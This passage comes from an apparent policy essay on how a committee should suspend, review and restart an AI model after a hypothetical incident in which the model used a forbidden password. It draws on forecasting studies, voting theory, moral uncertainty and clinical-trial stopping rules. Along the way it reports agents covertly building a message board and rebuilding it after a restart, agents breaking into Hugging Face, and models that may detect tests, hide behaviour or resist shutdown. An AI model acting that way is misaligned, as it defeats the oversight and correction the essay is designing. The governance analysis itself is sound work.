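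The committee can still use a modest version of Cooke's method. Before the engineers run their tests, each expert can predict how often saved copies of the model will use a forbidden password, and the committee can score those predictions within days. A good score would show that an expert understands how this model behaves, but it would be much weaker evidence that the expert's estimate of the risk of human extinction is accurate.

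### What happens when experts argue it out

The experts could instead talk until they agree. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who have the same prior beliefs, and who all know one another's conclusions, must agree. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this proof applies to many real disputes, because people seldom have the same prior beliefs.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how much argument changes people's forecasts in an existential-risk tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in various dangers. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Participants had an incentive to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither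 group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The figures below are medians from the institute's 2024 report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

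| | Sceptical group (11 people) | Worried group (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |
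| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Positions moved little, and many participants said the arguments hadn't caused the movement. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding didn't explain the gap between them. Both expected very capable AI this century, and they were fairly close on whether it would eventually do severe harm. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did.

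Readers who commented on the results disagreed about what that last difference means. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, whereas a sceptic can point out that it never has. Another accepted this but thought it didn't help the worried group, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. That reader saw the argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their good predictions as strong evidence that it was weak. This inference is less convincing because the same kind of people were so surprised by AI progress.

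The organisers also chose people because they disagreed strongly, and found the worried ones through the project's funder and the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. The three experts advising the committee may be less entrenched. Scientists who have tried similar collaborations on their own theories reported more encouraging results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

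Events may persuade people more than arguments do. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two forecasts of how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, made by the same people nine months apart on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. But 74% of participants stayed within a point of their earlier forecast, and the question was about AI's importance, not its danger.

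In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. These estimates are far closer than the two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction were in 2022. The committee can take advantage of this by asking its experts about the harm it could prevent this month. If that harm is large enough to justify a suspension, the experts don't have to agree about extinction.

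Forecasters in the same survey also gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance under slow progress, and a 10% chance under rapid progress, that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The committee could ask its experts for similar pairs of estimates. Suppose two of them agree that the danger is 30% if the model can recognise tests and 2% if it can't. One thinks there is an 80% chance that it can recognise them and the other thinks 10%, so their overall figures are 24% and 5%. They disagree only about whether the model can recognise tests, which the engineers can investigate.

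Even if the experts agreed completely, considerable doubt would remain. Murphy and colleagues found that, across the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Turning a crux into a test

A crux is a question whose answer would change both sides' views. One of the best in the adversarial collaboration was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory, and the worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The questions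 that mattered most to each group were also mostly different, so an investigation that satisfied one group would often not change the other's view.

Many questions that sound relevant aren't cruxes, because learning the answer wouldn't change a forecaster's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and would still put it at 3% whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured at least a hundred people before 2030.

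To find a crux in the password case, the chair can ask each expert how likely danger would be after each possible test result. Suppose engineers give saved copies of the model 200 tasks with a forbidden password within reach, and the model fails if the copies use the password more than five times. The worried expert puts the chance of failure at 60% and the sceptical one at 4%.

| | Now | If the model fails | If it passes |
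|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Sceptical expert | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |

Each expert's current estimate has to equal the average of the two estimates they would hold after the test, weighted by how likely they think each result is. For the worried expert, 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. An expert whose figures don't add up has made a mistake or hasn't thought about the test carefully.

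If the model fails the test, the experts will be 55 percentage points apart, further than they are now. But with a threshold of 15%, both will favour suspending the model if it fails and keeping it if it passes. A test can settle the decision even if the experts still disagree, as long as it puts them all on the same side of the threshold.

Before anyone runs the test, the experts should write down these figures, who will run it, when it ends and what counts as a failure. Small details of wording can change what counts. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, but this didn't count because both were already public. The committee should likewise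 decide in advance whether a copy fails if it reads the password but never enters it.

### When the premises win and the conclusion loses

Splitting a disagreement into smaller questions creates a new problem. Suppose a committee of three agrees to shut the model down permanently if and only if it tends to ignore its limits and would do serious damage before engineers could react.

| | Does the model tend to ignore its limits? | Would it do serious damage before engineers could react? | Shut it down? |
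|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's opinions are consistent, but each premise for a shutdown wins a majority and the shutdown itself does not. This is called the *discursive dilemma*. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule, not just simple majority, can avoid such contradictions in every case if it allows members any consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way.

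The committee can avoid this problem by voting only on the premises and accepting the conclusion that follows, or by voting only on the conclusion. Voting on premises produces a decision with reasons that the company can publish and later check. It is also more likely to shut down a dangerous model. Suppose seven members each judge each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently. When both premises are true, a majority vote on each premise leads to shutdown in 93% of cases. A vote on the conclusion does so in only 78%, because a member has to be right about both premises to vote for shutdown. When only one premise is true, voting on premises wrongly shuts the model down in about 3% of cases, and voting on the conclusion does so in 1.5%. If failing to shut down a dangerous model is much worse than shutting one down needlessly, these figures favour voting on premises.

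But voting on premises gives a lot of power to whoever chooses them. A chair who wanted to keep the model could add a third premise, such as whether a shutdown would stop rivals from building something similar. Members can also misstate their opinions to get the result they want. Member B, who opposes a shutdown, could prevent one by pretending to doubt that the model ignores its limits.

Much of the dilemma comes from rounding probabilities to yes or no. Suppose each "yes" in the table means 90% and each "no" means 10%, with the figure for damage assuming that the model ignores its limits. Multiplying each member's two figures gives a probability of danger of 81% for A and 9% for both B and C. For a permanent shutdown with a threshold of about 17%, as in the earlier example, B and C vote against stopping the model. For a short suspension with a threshold of 1%, all three vote to stop it,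 and there is no contradiction. A committee that asks for probabilities will therefore face the dilemma mainly when it considers permanent shutdown.

### When the disagreement is about values

No test can show how much future generations should count. Bostrom's two estimates of the losses from delay differ on this question, which matters most when considering a permanent shutdown.

Suppose the investigation ends without a clear answer. The seven members agree on the probability of danger and have three options. Five members count only people alive now, and two also count future generations. The invented numbers below show how much worse each option is than the best one under each view.

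| Option | Present people only | Future generations included |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the model | 0 | 100 |
| Restricted use on isolated projects | 25 | 50 |
| Leave it off for good | 90 | 0 |

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for choosing it are on a given moral view. A person who is unsure which view is right multiplies the option's score on each view by the probability that the view is correct, then adds the results. The book is about individuals, but the committee can use its members' shares as weights. The expected shortfall is then 29 for restarting the model, 32 for restricted use and 64 for leaving it off, so the committee restarts it.

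This assumes that a point on one view is worth the same as a point on the other, which is hard to justify. Without that assumption, the view with the largest stakes can dominate even if few people hold it. For example, someone who counts trillions of future people might say that the numbers in the last column should be a hundred times larger. The best choice would then change to leaving the model off for good, even if that view had only a little over 1% of the weight.

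When the views share no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues suggest rescaling them so that each view's scores have the same spread. With these numbers, rescaling again favors restarting the model. Critics reply that some views do imply that more is at stake than others do, and that rescaling erases this difference.

The *moral parliament*, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord worked out in 2021, avoids the problem of units by replacing addition with bargaining. Imagined delegates represent each view in proportion to its probability, and they negotiate before voting. To give minorities some influence, the delegates can bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. Without a deal, there would be a 5/7 chance of a restart and a 2/7 chance of leaving the model off. The expected shortfall would be 26 on the present-people view and 71 on the other. Restricted use would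 reduce these shortfalls to 25 and 50, so both sides prefer it. Multiplying either view's numbers by a hundred would not change that preference.

The method doesn't determine exactly what delegates would agree to, and with more options, different bargaining rules can lead to different deals. It also loses most of the sensitivity to stakes that the other method has too much of. But it suits a real committee well, since the members can negotiate. They should remember that no delegate represents patients who might benefit from the model or people not yet born.

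*Minimax regret*, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, doesn't require probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out to be than the best alternative, and the table already shows these figures. The committee finds each option's largest regret on either view, then chooses the option with the smallest one. The largest regrets are 100 for restarting, 50 for restricted use and 90 for leaving the model off, so the committee would choose restricted use.

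Ignoring probabilities is also the method's great weakness. If the members use it to decide whether to stop a model that may be dangerous, and count failing to stop a dangerous model as 99 times worse than stopping a safe one, they have to suspend the model even when the chance of danger is one in a million. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose someone adds the option of releasing the model to the public, which scores 80 points better than a restart for present people but is disastrous for future generations. The largest regret for restricted use rises from 50 to 105, while for a restart it stays at 100, so under this method the committee should now restart the model.

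| Method | Choice with the numbers above | Choice if the future view's numbers are 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, without rescaling | Restart | Leave it off for good |
| Moral parliament | Restricted use | Restricted use |
| Minimax regret | Restricted use | Leave it off for good |

A committee with time for only one calculation should probably run it with the stakes both ways round, as in this table. If the answer changes, the members are arguing about how to compare two views of the future.

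### Options that several camps can accept

People often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Experts who disagree about a model's safety could reach one on restricted use. Those who think the model is safe keep most of its work, those who fear it get its access to passwords removed, and those who trust neither side's theory get more evidence of how it behaves.

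The three experts show how this can work. Let a needless suspension cost 15 and a missed stop 85, which gives a threshold of 15%. Suppose restricting the model costs 4 in lost work if it is safe, and prevents four-fifths of the damage if it is dangerous, leaving a loss of 17. The expected losses are:

| Expert's probability of danger | Keep running | Restrict | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 4.1 | 14.9 |
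| 10% | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 42.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 |

All three experts rank restriction first or second. The most sceptical and the most worried each give up only about three points by accepting it, whereas the sceptic would lose 14 points if the committee suspended the model and the worried expert would lose 35 if it kept the model. Restriction is the best option at any probability between about 6% and 39%. The average, the geometric mean and the median all fall in that range, so the members don't have to agree on a formula.

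The compromise depends on the restrictions working. If they prevented only a tenth of the damage, either keeping the model or suspending it would always be better than restricting it, whatever the probability. The chief executive's compromise in *AI 2027* of continuing at near full speed with better monitoring had this weakness. Weak restrictions can still win a vote because they spare each side a defeat. Before accepting any restrictions, the members should have the engineers use saved copies of the model to attack them and measure how much gets through.

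## Holding, reviewing and restarting

After the password incident, an executive halts the AI model for the night, and two days later the committee votes on a suspension. The members will later have to extend, relax or end it. If the company has prepared only for the first vote, those later decisions may depend on which members have grown tired of the subject.

### Approval that gets harder as a pause gets longer

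Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government-run AI project lets any technical employee halt a training run. Within an hour, the employee must send a justification to two teams, one that checks whether staff follow the safety rules and one that estimates the project's risk. The longer the pause lasts, the more senior the person who has to approve it. The board makes the final decision on whether to resume, after the technical staff give it a safety case that includes a plan for emergencies after the restart.

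The stages match how long a mistaken decision would delay the project, from an hour for a junior engineer to possibly months for a board.

The plan does not specify what happens if the hour runs out and nobody senior has answered the phone. The run would restart if a longer pause needs approval, but it would stay paused if only the board can resume training.

### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord

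Toyota answers that question with its andon cord, which assembly workers pull when they notice a problem. Pulling it usually doesn't stop production, although Hastings-Woodhouse and Rosenbacke and colleagues both describe it as doing so. According to Toyota's own booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), pulling the cord lights a lamp while the line keeps moving to a fixed position, which gives a supervisor time to come and help. The line stops there if the team leader can't solve the problem or, according to the training firm Gemba Academy's blog, doesn't arrive in time.

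Workers at a Toyota plant in Kentucky pull the cord about 5,000 times a day while building 2,000 vehicles, according to Gemba Academy, which relied on Toyota's virtual tour and doesn't know how many pulls stop the line. In Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012), a visitor to a plant in Japan reports seeing workers pull cords almost without a break and the line stop once. Neither blog gives a proper count, but both suggest that alarms far outnumber stops. Toyota can handle so many alarms because it has a team leader for about every eight workers, who can reach the problem before the line has to stop.

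Construction and manufacturing companies often rely on stop-work authority, a policy that lets workers stop a job they consider unsafe. There is little research on how workers use it. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), Havinga spent three months at a water company, partly riding along with six repair crews. The crews stopped work frequently, usually by handing the job to a better-equipped or better-placed crew, and they didn't think of this as a safety decision. Safety procedures made them consider stopping but seldom led them to stop. If one crew couldn't follow a procedure at a site, the next crew probably couldn't either, so stopping seemed pointless.

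*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) found that whether workers stop depends on circumstances as well as on their willingness. For *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (2017), Greenshields interviewed six people from dangerous industries in western Canada and concluded that formal schemes don't work the way companies advertise them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the assertiveness training that airlines give junior crew. That training is part of wider programmes, however, and Havinga and colleagues cite reviews that found no improvement in safety from them. All of this evidence comes from small studies of physical work, and none of it shows how engineers would treat a profitable AI model.

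Still, the water crews stopped easily when someone else could finish the job. An AI company could likewise keep an older model ready, so that an engineer who distrusts the current model can move the task to the older one without having to accuse anyone.

The number of stops is hard to interpret on its own. A safety practitioner quoted in the magazine Safety+Health thinks frequent use of stop-work authority points to a larger problem in the workplace. But Gemba Academy cites a remark by Taiichi Ohno, who did much to create Toyota's system, that a line that never stops is either extremely good or extremely bad. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather count the decisions that changed after someone objected. They also regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". The committee's company could test its power to stop by halting the model on an ordinary day and timing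 how long that takes.

### What happens if nobody decides

Every rule for stopping or restarting needs a default, the outcome that follows when the people in charge are tied, late or unreachable. Suppose each of the seven members independently has a 60% chance of wanting to restart the model. If the model stays off unless five vote to restart it, it has a 42% chance of coming back. If the suspension ends unless five vote to extend it, the chance is 90%, even though the members, their opinions and the required majority are the same.

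If one member misses the first vote and has no substitute, the chance that five of the remaining six want a restart falls to 23%.

Ties need no separate rule if three members can stop the model and five must agree to restart it, because a 3–3 vote then switches off a running model and leaves a suspended one off. Late decisions do need a rule, and the default should be whichever option has the lower expected loss on the available evidence. If the chance of danger is 5% and the threshold for keeping the model off is 1%, it should stay off. A hospital that depends on a model might instead need to switch to an older version by default.

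A default also determines who has to arrange a meeting. If the model stays off unless a meeting decides to restart it, that job falls to the executives who want it back. They are best able to do it because they have assistants, budgets and daily reminders of what the suspension is costing, while a worried engineer has much less.

Committee members who favor the suspension can prolong it by being hard to reach. A deadline helps if missing it passes the decision to someone else. If the on-call executive doesn't answer within an hour, the decision can pass to a second executive. If the committee hasn't voted within four days, substitutes can vote in its place. This also limits the disruption a saboteur can cause with a false alarm, without letting a dangerous model restart because somebody missed a call.

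### How trial committees decide when to stop

Medicine has decades of experience with committees that repeatedly decide whether to recommend stopping a trial. A large clinical trial compares patients who receive a new treatment with a control group that receives a placebo or the usual treatment. A data monitoring committee reviews the results every few months. Its members are typically a few doctors and at least one statistician from outside the company running the trial. They can recommend stopping because the treatment clearly works, because it does harm, or because the trial has become unlikely to answer its question, which is called futility. The company and its doctors normally don't see the interim results, so they can't lobby for a decision when the results look good.

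One such committee prevented many deaths. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors were already prescribing them on the assumption that fewer irregular beats meant fewer deaths. In 1989, on its monitoring committee's recommendation, the trial stopped giving patients two of the drugs earlier than planned. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

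Checking the results often makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance for one. Researchers usually call a difference between the two groups significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a measure of how much results vary by chance. In a single check, a drug with no effect will show a significant difference 5% of the time, seeming helpful in half of those cases and harmful in the other half. If the committee checks five times and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to 14%.

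In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that start very high and come down as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, the difference needed at look k is

2.04 × √(5 / k)

standard errors. This keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5%.

| Look | Share of data collected | Standard errors needed to stop | Chance of so large a difference if the drug does nothing | False alarms so far if 1.96 is always enough |
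|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% | 14.2% |

At the first look, only an overwhelming result stops the trial. By the last look, the boundary is close to the usual critical value of 1.96, so the committee loses very little by having looked early. Many committees accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

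Even a trial that stops properly can overstate a treatment's benefit. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. The shortened trials reported much larger benefits, with relative risks 29% lower on average. If full-length trials found that a drug cut deaths from 10% to 8%, a typical shortened trial would report a cut to about 5.7%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other events, and it appeared whether or not the trial had a formal stopping rule. A rule limits how often a useless drug is judged effective, but a trial that stops when results look best still tends to stop when chance has inflated the benefit.

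Some statisticians objected that this comparison exaggerates the problem, because removing the trials with lucky early results leaves a set that slightly understates how well the drugs work. That may explain some of the gap, but early results are still not a safe guide to a drug's effectiveness.

### Repeated votes on a suspended model

Repeated reviews by the seven members are dangerous mainly when the question is whether to restart. If each member has a 20% chance of wrongly voting to restart a dangerous model, the chance that at least five do so at one meeting is about 0.5%. If supporters of a restart can call a vote every week for twelve weeks, and members decide from scratch each time, the chance that at least one vote wrongly passes is about 5.5%. Real members would remember last week's arguments, so the increase would be smaller, but a rule against voting again without new evidence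 has no downside.

Because the members are estimating a probability of danger, which they can update after every test, they don't need O'Brien and Fleming's exact boundaries. But they do have to count every result. Suppose again that a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time, and that the probability of danger starts at 5%. After a failure and two passes, it is 2%, which is too high to restart. A member who remembers only the two passes would put it at 0.3%. Earlier failures count for somewhat less if engineers have changed the model in between, but the engineers would have to support that claim.

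An early restart should also require better results than a late one. Waiting has option value if the members expect to learn more next month, so they should restart in week two only if the probability of danger is well below 1%.

Much of the trial method doesn't apply to a suspended AI model. The committee has no control group. It can give an older model the same tasks, but the two models differ in many ways besides the suspected fault. Bassler and colleagues could detect the exaggeration only because there were hundreds of other trials on the same questions, and nobody has hundreds of suspended AI models to compare. A model might also behave differently because it detects a test, which patients don't do.

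Most importantly, the heart trial's board could compare deaths in the two groups and use the result to protect everyone who would have taken the drugs later. If a model escapes control, it may be too late to protect anyone, so the committee has to act on near misses and tests of saved copies.

### Pauses that end before anyone has learned anything

Pressure to end a suspension starts on the first day, because staff notice the work they can't do but can't see the harm the suspension may be preventing. The easiest way to relieve that pressure is to fix whatever caused the alarm and restart the AI.

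Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN-appointed panel, describe how a restart can fail. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI used an internal service as a message board to exchange messages they weren't supposed to send. The company rebuilt the service and wiped the board but didn't remove whatever had led the agents to build it, and they built another within days of evaluations restarting.

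In the password case, deleting the password from the log file would be a similar repair. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can make things worse, because a model may learn to pass the test or hide the behaviour. Before the committee hears what engineers can fix quickly, it should therefore decide what it needs to know.

The best protection is to write down the restart conditions before the results are in, as in the plan for a clinical trial. Otherwise, the pass mark may shift to fit the results. One condition might be that saved copies never use a forbidden password in a set number of tests. The committee can choose that number using the statisticians' rule of three, by which n tests without a failure give about 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n.

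Suppose the model handles 60,000 tasks a month, and one in a hundred gives it access to a password it is forbidden to use. It then has 600 opportunities a month to misuse one. If it misuses none in 200 tests, the true misuse rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or nine misuses a month. To be confident of less than one a month, the engineers need 1,800 tests without a misuse. This calculation assumes the copies behave the same way in tests as they do at work, so the conditions for restarting should also cover how the engineers checked that assumption, what caused the original incident and who outside the team confirmed the answer.

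### "Not today"

The opposite failure is a pause that never ends. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date for a powerful AI arrives, the people in charge think "not today" and set another date.

Suppose, for example, that restarting the model brings each member 10 points of worry and public scrutiny, whenever it happens, and each month's delay does 2 points of harm. A member who weighs all months equally compares 10 for restarting now with 12 for restarting next month, and restarts now. A member who counts next month's worry and scrutiny at only half compares 10 with 7 (5 + 2), and waits. The comparison is the same a month later, so this member waits again. After a year, the delay has done the company 24 points of harm to avoid 10 points of worry and scrutiny.

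Bostrom adds that delay can become endless even if every individual is consistent. If the people with influence are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by the end of that wait a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

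Competition offers less protection in the committee's case, because the company can keep up with its rivals by moving on to its next model. The suspended model then becomes obsolete without anyone finding out what was wrong with it. The answer may still matter a great deal, because the suspended model helped write its successor.

Expiry dates are the usual remedy for things that drag on, but they suit permission to run an AI better than they suit a suspension. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI agent to have a named owner and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it, as some laws lapse unless renewed. They cite a survey, conducted for a company that sells control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. An expiry date works well there because an agent that everyone has forgotten gets switched off. If a suspension expired in the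 same way, a possibly dangerous model would be switched back on because nobody had remembered to renew the suspension.

The committee's sole authority should expire after three months. If its members haven't agreed by then to restart the model or retire it, the model stays off and an outside panel decides. Anyone who votes for an extension before that deadline should have to name the test result they are waiting for and say when engineers can produce it. If no test could change enough votes, the committee can end the investigation for futility, as clinical trials do. It can then limit the model to isolated work or retire it with the weights saved.

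### Time to build and time to check

A suspension also achieves little if the company builds new models faster than anyone can check them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish two figures for each new generation of models: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review that it defined beforehand.

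Suppose a company finishes a new version every two months, but its only review team needs three months for each. After a year it has built six versions and checked four, and the backlog keeps growing by two a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved findings that a company carries into the next generation *review debt*. They stress that build and review times don't measure safety, because a long review can be poor and a short one excellent. Checking also doesn't have to be faster than building. But the gap between the two times is a warning that the company may soon be deciding about systems nobody has had time to examine.

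A rule published in advance should stop the company from taking the next step until it has finished the reviews the rule lists. The company could start timing the building work late or declare a review complete when it isn't, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to time both the building and the reviews. Until there is one, the company would do the timing itself and publish its definitions.

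In the running example, engineers may need three months to explain the password incident, while another team finishes the successor in two. The committee should therefore extend the suspension to the successor until reviewers have checked the code that the suspended model wrote for it. This makes the suspension more expensive, which may change some members' votes. But without that condition, the company could deploy a successor with the same fault in the second month.

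### From the first hour to the third month

The timetable below assumes three votes to suspend and five to restart.

| When | What happens | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | A tripwire cuts the model's network access. The engineer on duty halts it and writes a short justification. | The model stays off and a second executive gets the call. |
| First night | The executive on call extends the halt under their own name. Staff switch to an older model. | The model stays off until the committee votes. |
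| Day 2 | The committee votes on a three-month suspension that also covers the successor. It writes the restart conditions and appoints investigators. | The model stays off and substitutes vote on day 4. |
| Week 2 | Engineers report the first tests on saved copies. With five votes, the committee can allow work on one isolated project. | The full suspension continues. |
| Week 6 | Outside reviewers repeat the main tests. The committee asks whether the remaining work can still change its decision. | The suspension continues and the chair must explain the delay in writing. |
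| Month 3 | Five votes restart the model if it meets the conditions. Otherwise, the committee retires it or sets one fixed extension to wait for a named result. | The model stays off and the decision passes to an outside panel. |

If fewer than three members vote for suspension on day two, the overnight halt ends. The model should still return without access to stored passwords, since nobody will yet know why it used one.

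A restart in the third month should begin with limited tools and a permission that expires after a month. At the restart, the engineers will have thousands of test results, but because the model has been suspended, they will have no record of how the repaired version behaves in real work. The logs from the first month, kept where the model can't change them, will be the best new evidence since the incident, and the members should read them before voting on whether to renew the permission.

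## Judging real decisions: AI companies' stops and releases

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both made decisions much like the one facing the seven committee members. They halted training, held back new models or limited who could use them. Judging each case means asking who decided, what triggered the decision, what stopped and for how long, who could have overruled it, whether anyone objected, and who allowed the restart. Both companies have disclosed much more about triggers and dates than about who decided.

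### Who can stop a model on paper

At OpenAI, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group studies the evidence and makes recommendations. Under the company's 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone he appoints then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Since September 2024, the board's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay a release until the company deals with its concerns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage from training to public release. The determinations from these reviews "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, so it is unclear whether either body must see every decision.

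Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had enough safeguards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, was set up to elect a majority of the company's directors. The trust can therefore influence who runs Anthropic, but it doesn't vote on whether to stop a model.

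Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils review the plan for a model that reaches a warning level. Under Microsoft's framework from the same year, executives for AI governance or their delegates approve high-risk models. In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division added a draft code of conduct requiring that its models never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of that rule but point out that it doesn't settle who would order the shutdown.

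In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of this kind that twelve companies had published by then. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, based their 65 criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas, including governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision-makers. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework didn't mention it to 100% for a full and firm commitment. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked the results for consistency.

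| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best provision on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% |

Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and their frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The last row shows what a company could score by copying the best provision any competitor has adopted. The gap between that row and the median is widest for governance, so unsolved science is unlikely to explain the poor governance scores.

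These scores measure what companies wrote, and their behavior may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues also used Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 rewrite, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. California law may even encourage vague commitments, such as "may" instead of "will", because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

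### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-documented vote at an AI company was on removing a chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board voted him out because they thought he had not been consistently candid with them. A law firm later reviewed the decision and concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

Nobody had the legal power to overrule the board, but more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. One of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman also signed it. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four directors left the board.

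The directors had the votes they needed, but too little support among the people who had to keep working afterwards. They also explained very little to staff, which made it hard for anyone outside the boardroom to defend them. A committee that suspends a valuable model could meet similar resistance, especially if employees expect the suspension to lower the value of their shares. It should write down its reasons beforehand so that it can send them to staff when it announces the vote.

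### OpenAI's August pause and the release of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the part of its reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*.

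OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra at the same time. On 7 August it had said it couldn't rule out Astra's hacking abilities reaching "Critical", the highest level in its framework. On 1 September it confirmed that they had, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

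This was a restriction in the sense used for the committee's options. Refusing hacking requests helps prevent customers from misusing the model, but it does much less to prevent the model from breaking into a system on its own during an ordinary task, as the agents did in July. The password incident is a danger of the second kind, so the seven members couldn't deal with it just by choosing more trustworthy users.

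### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

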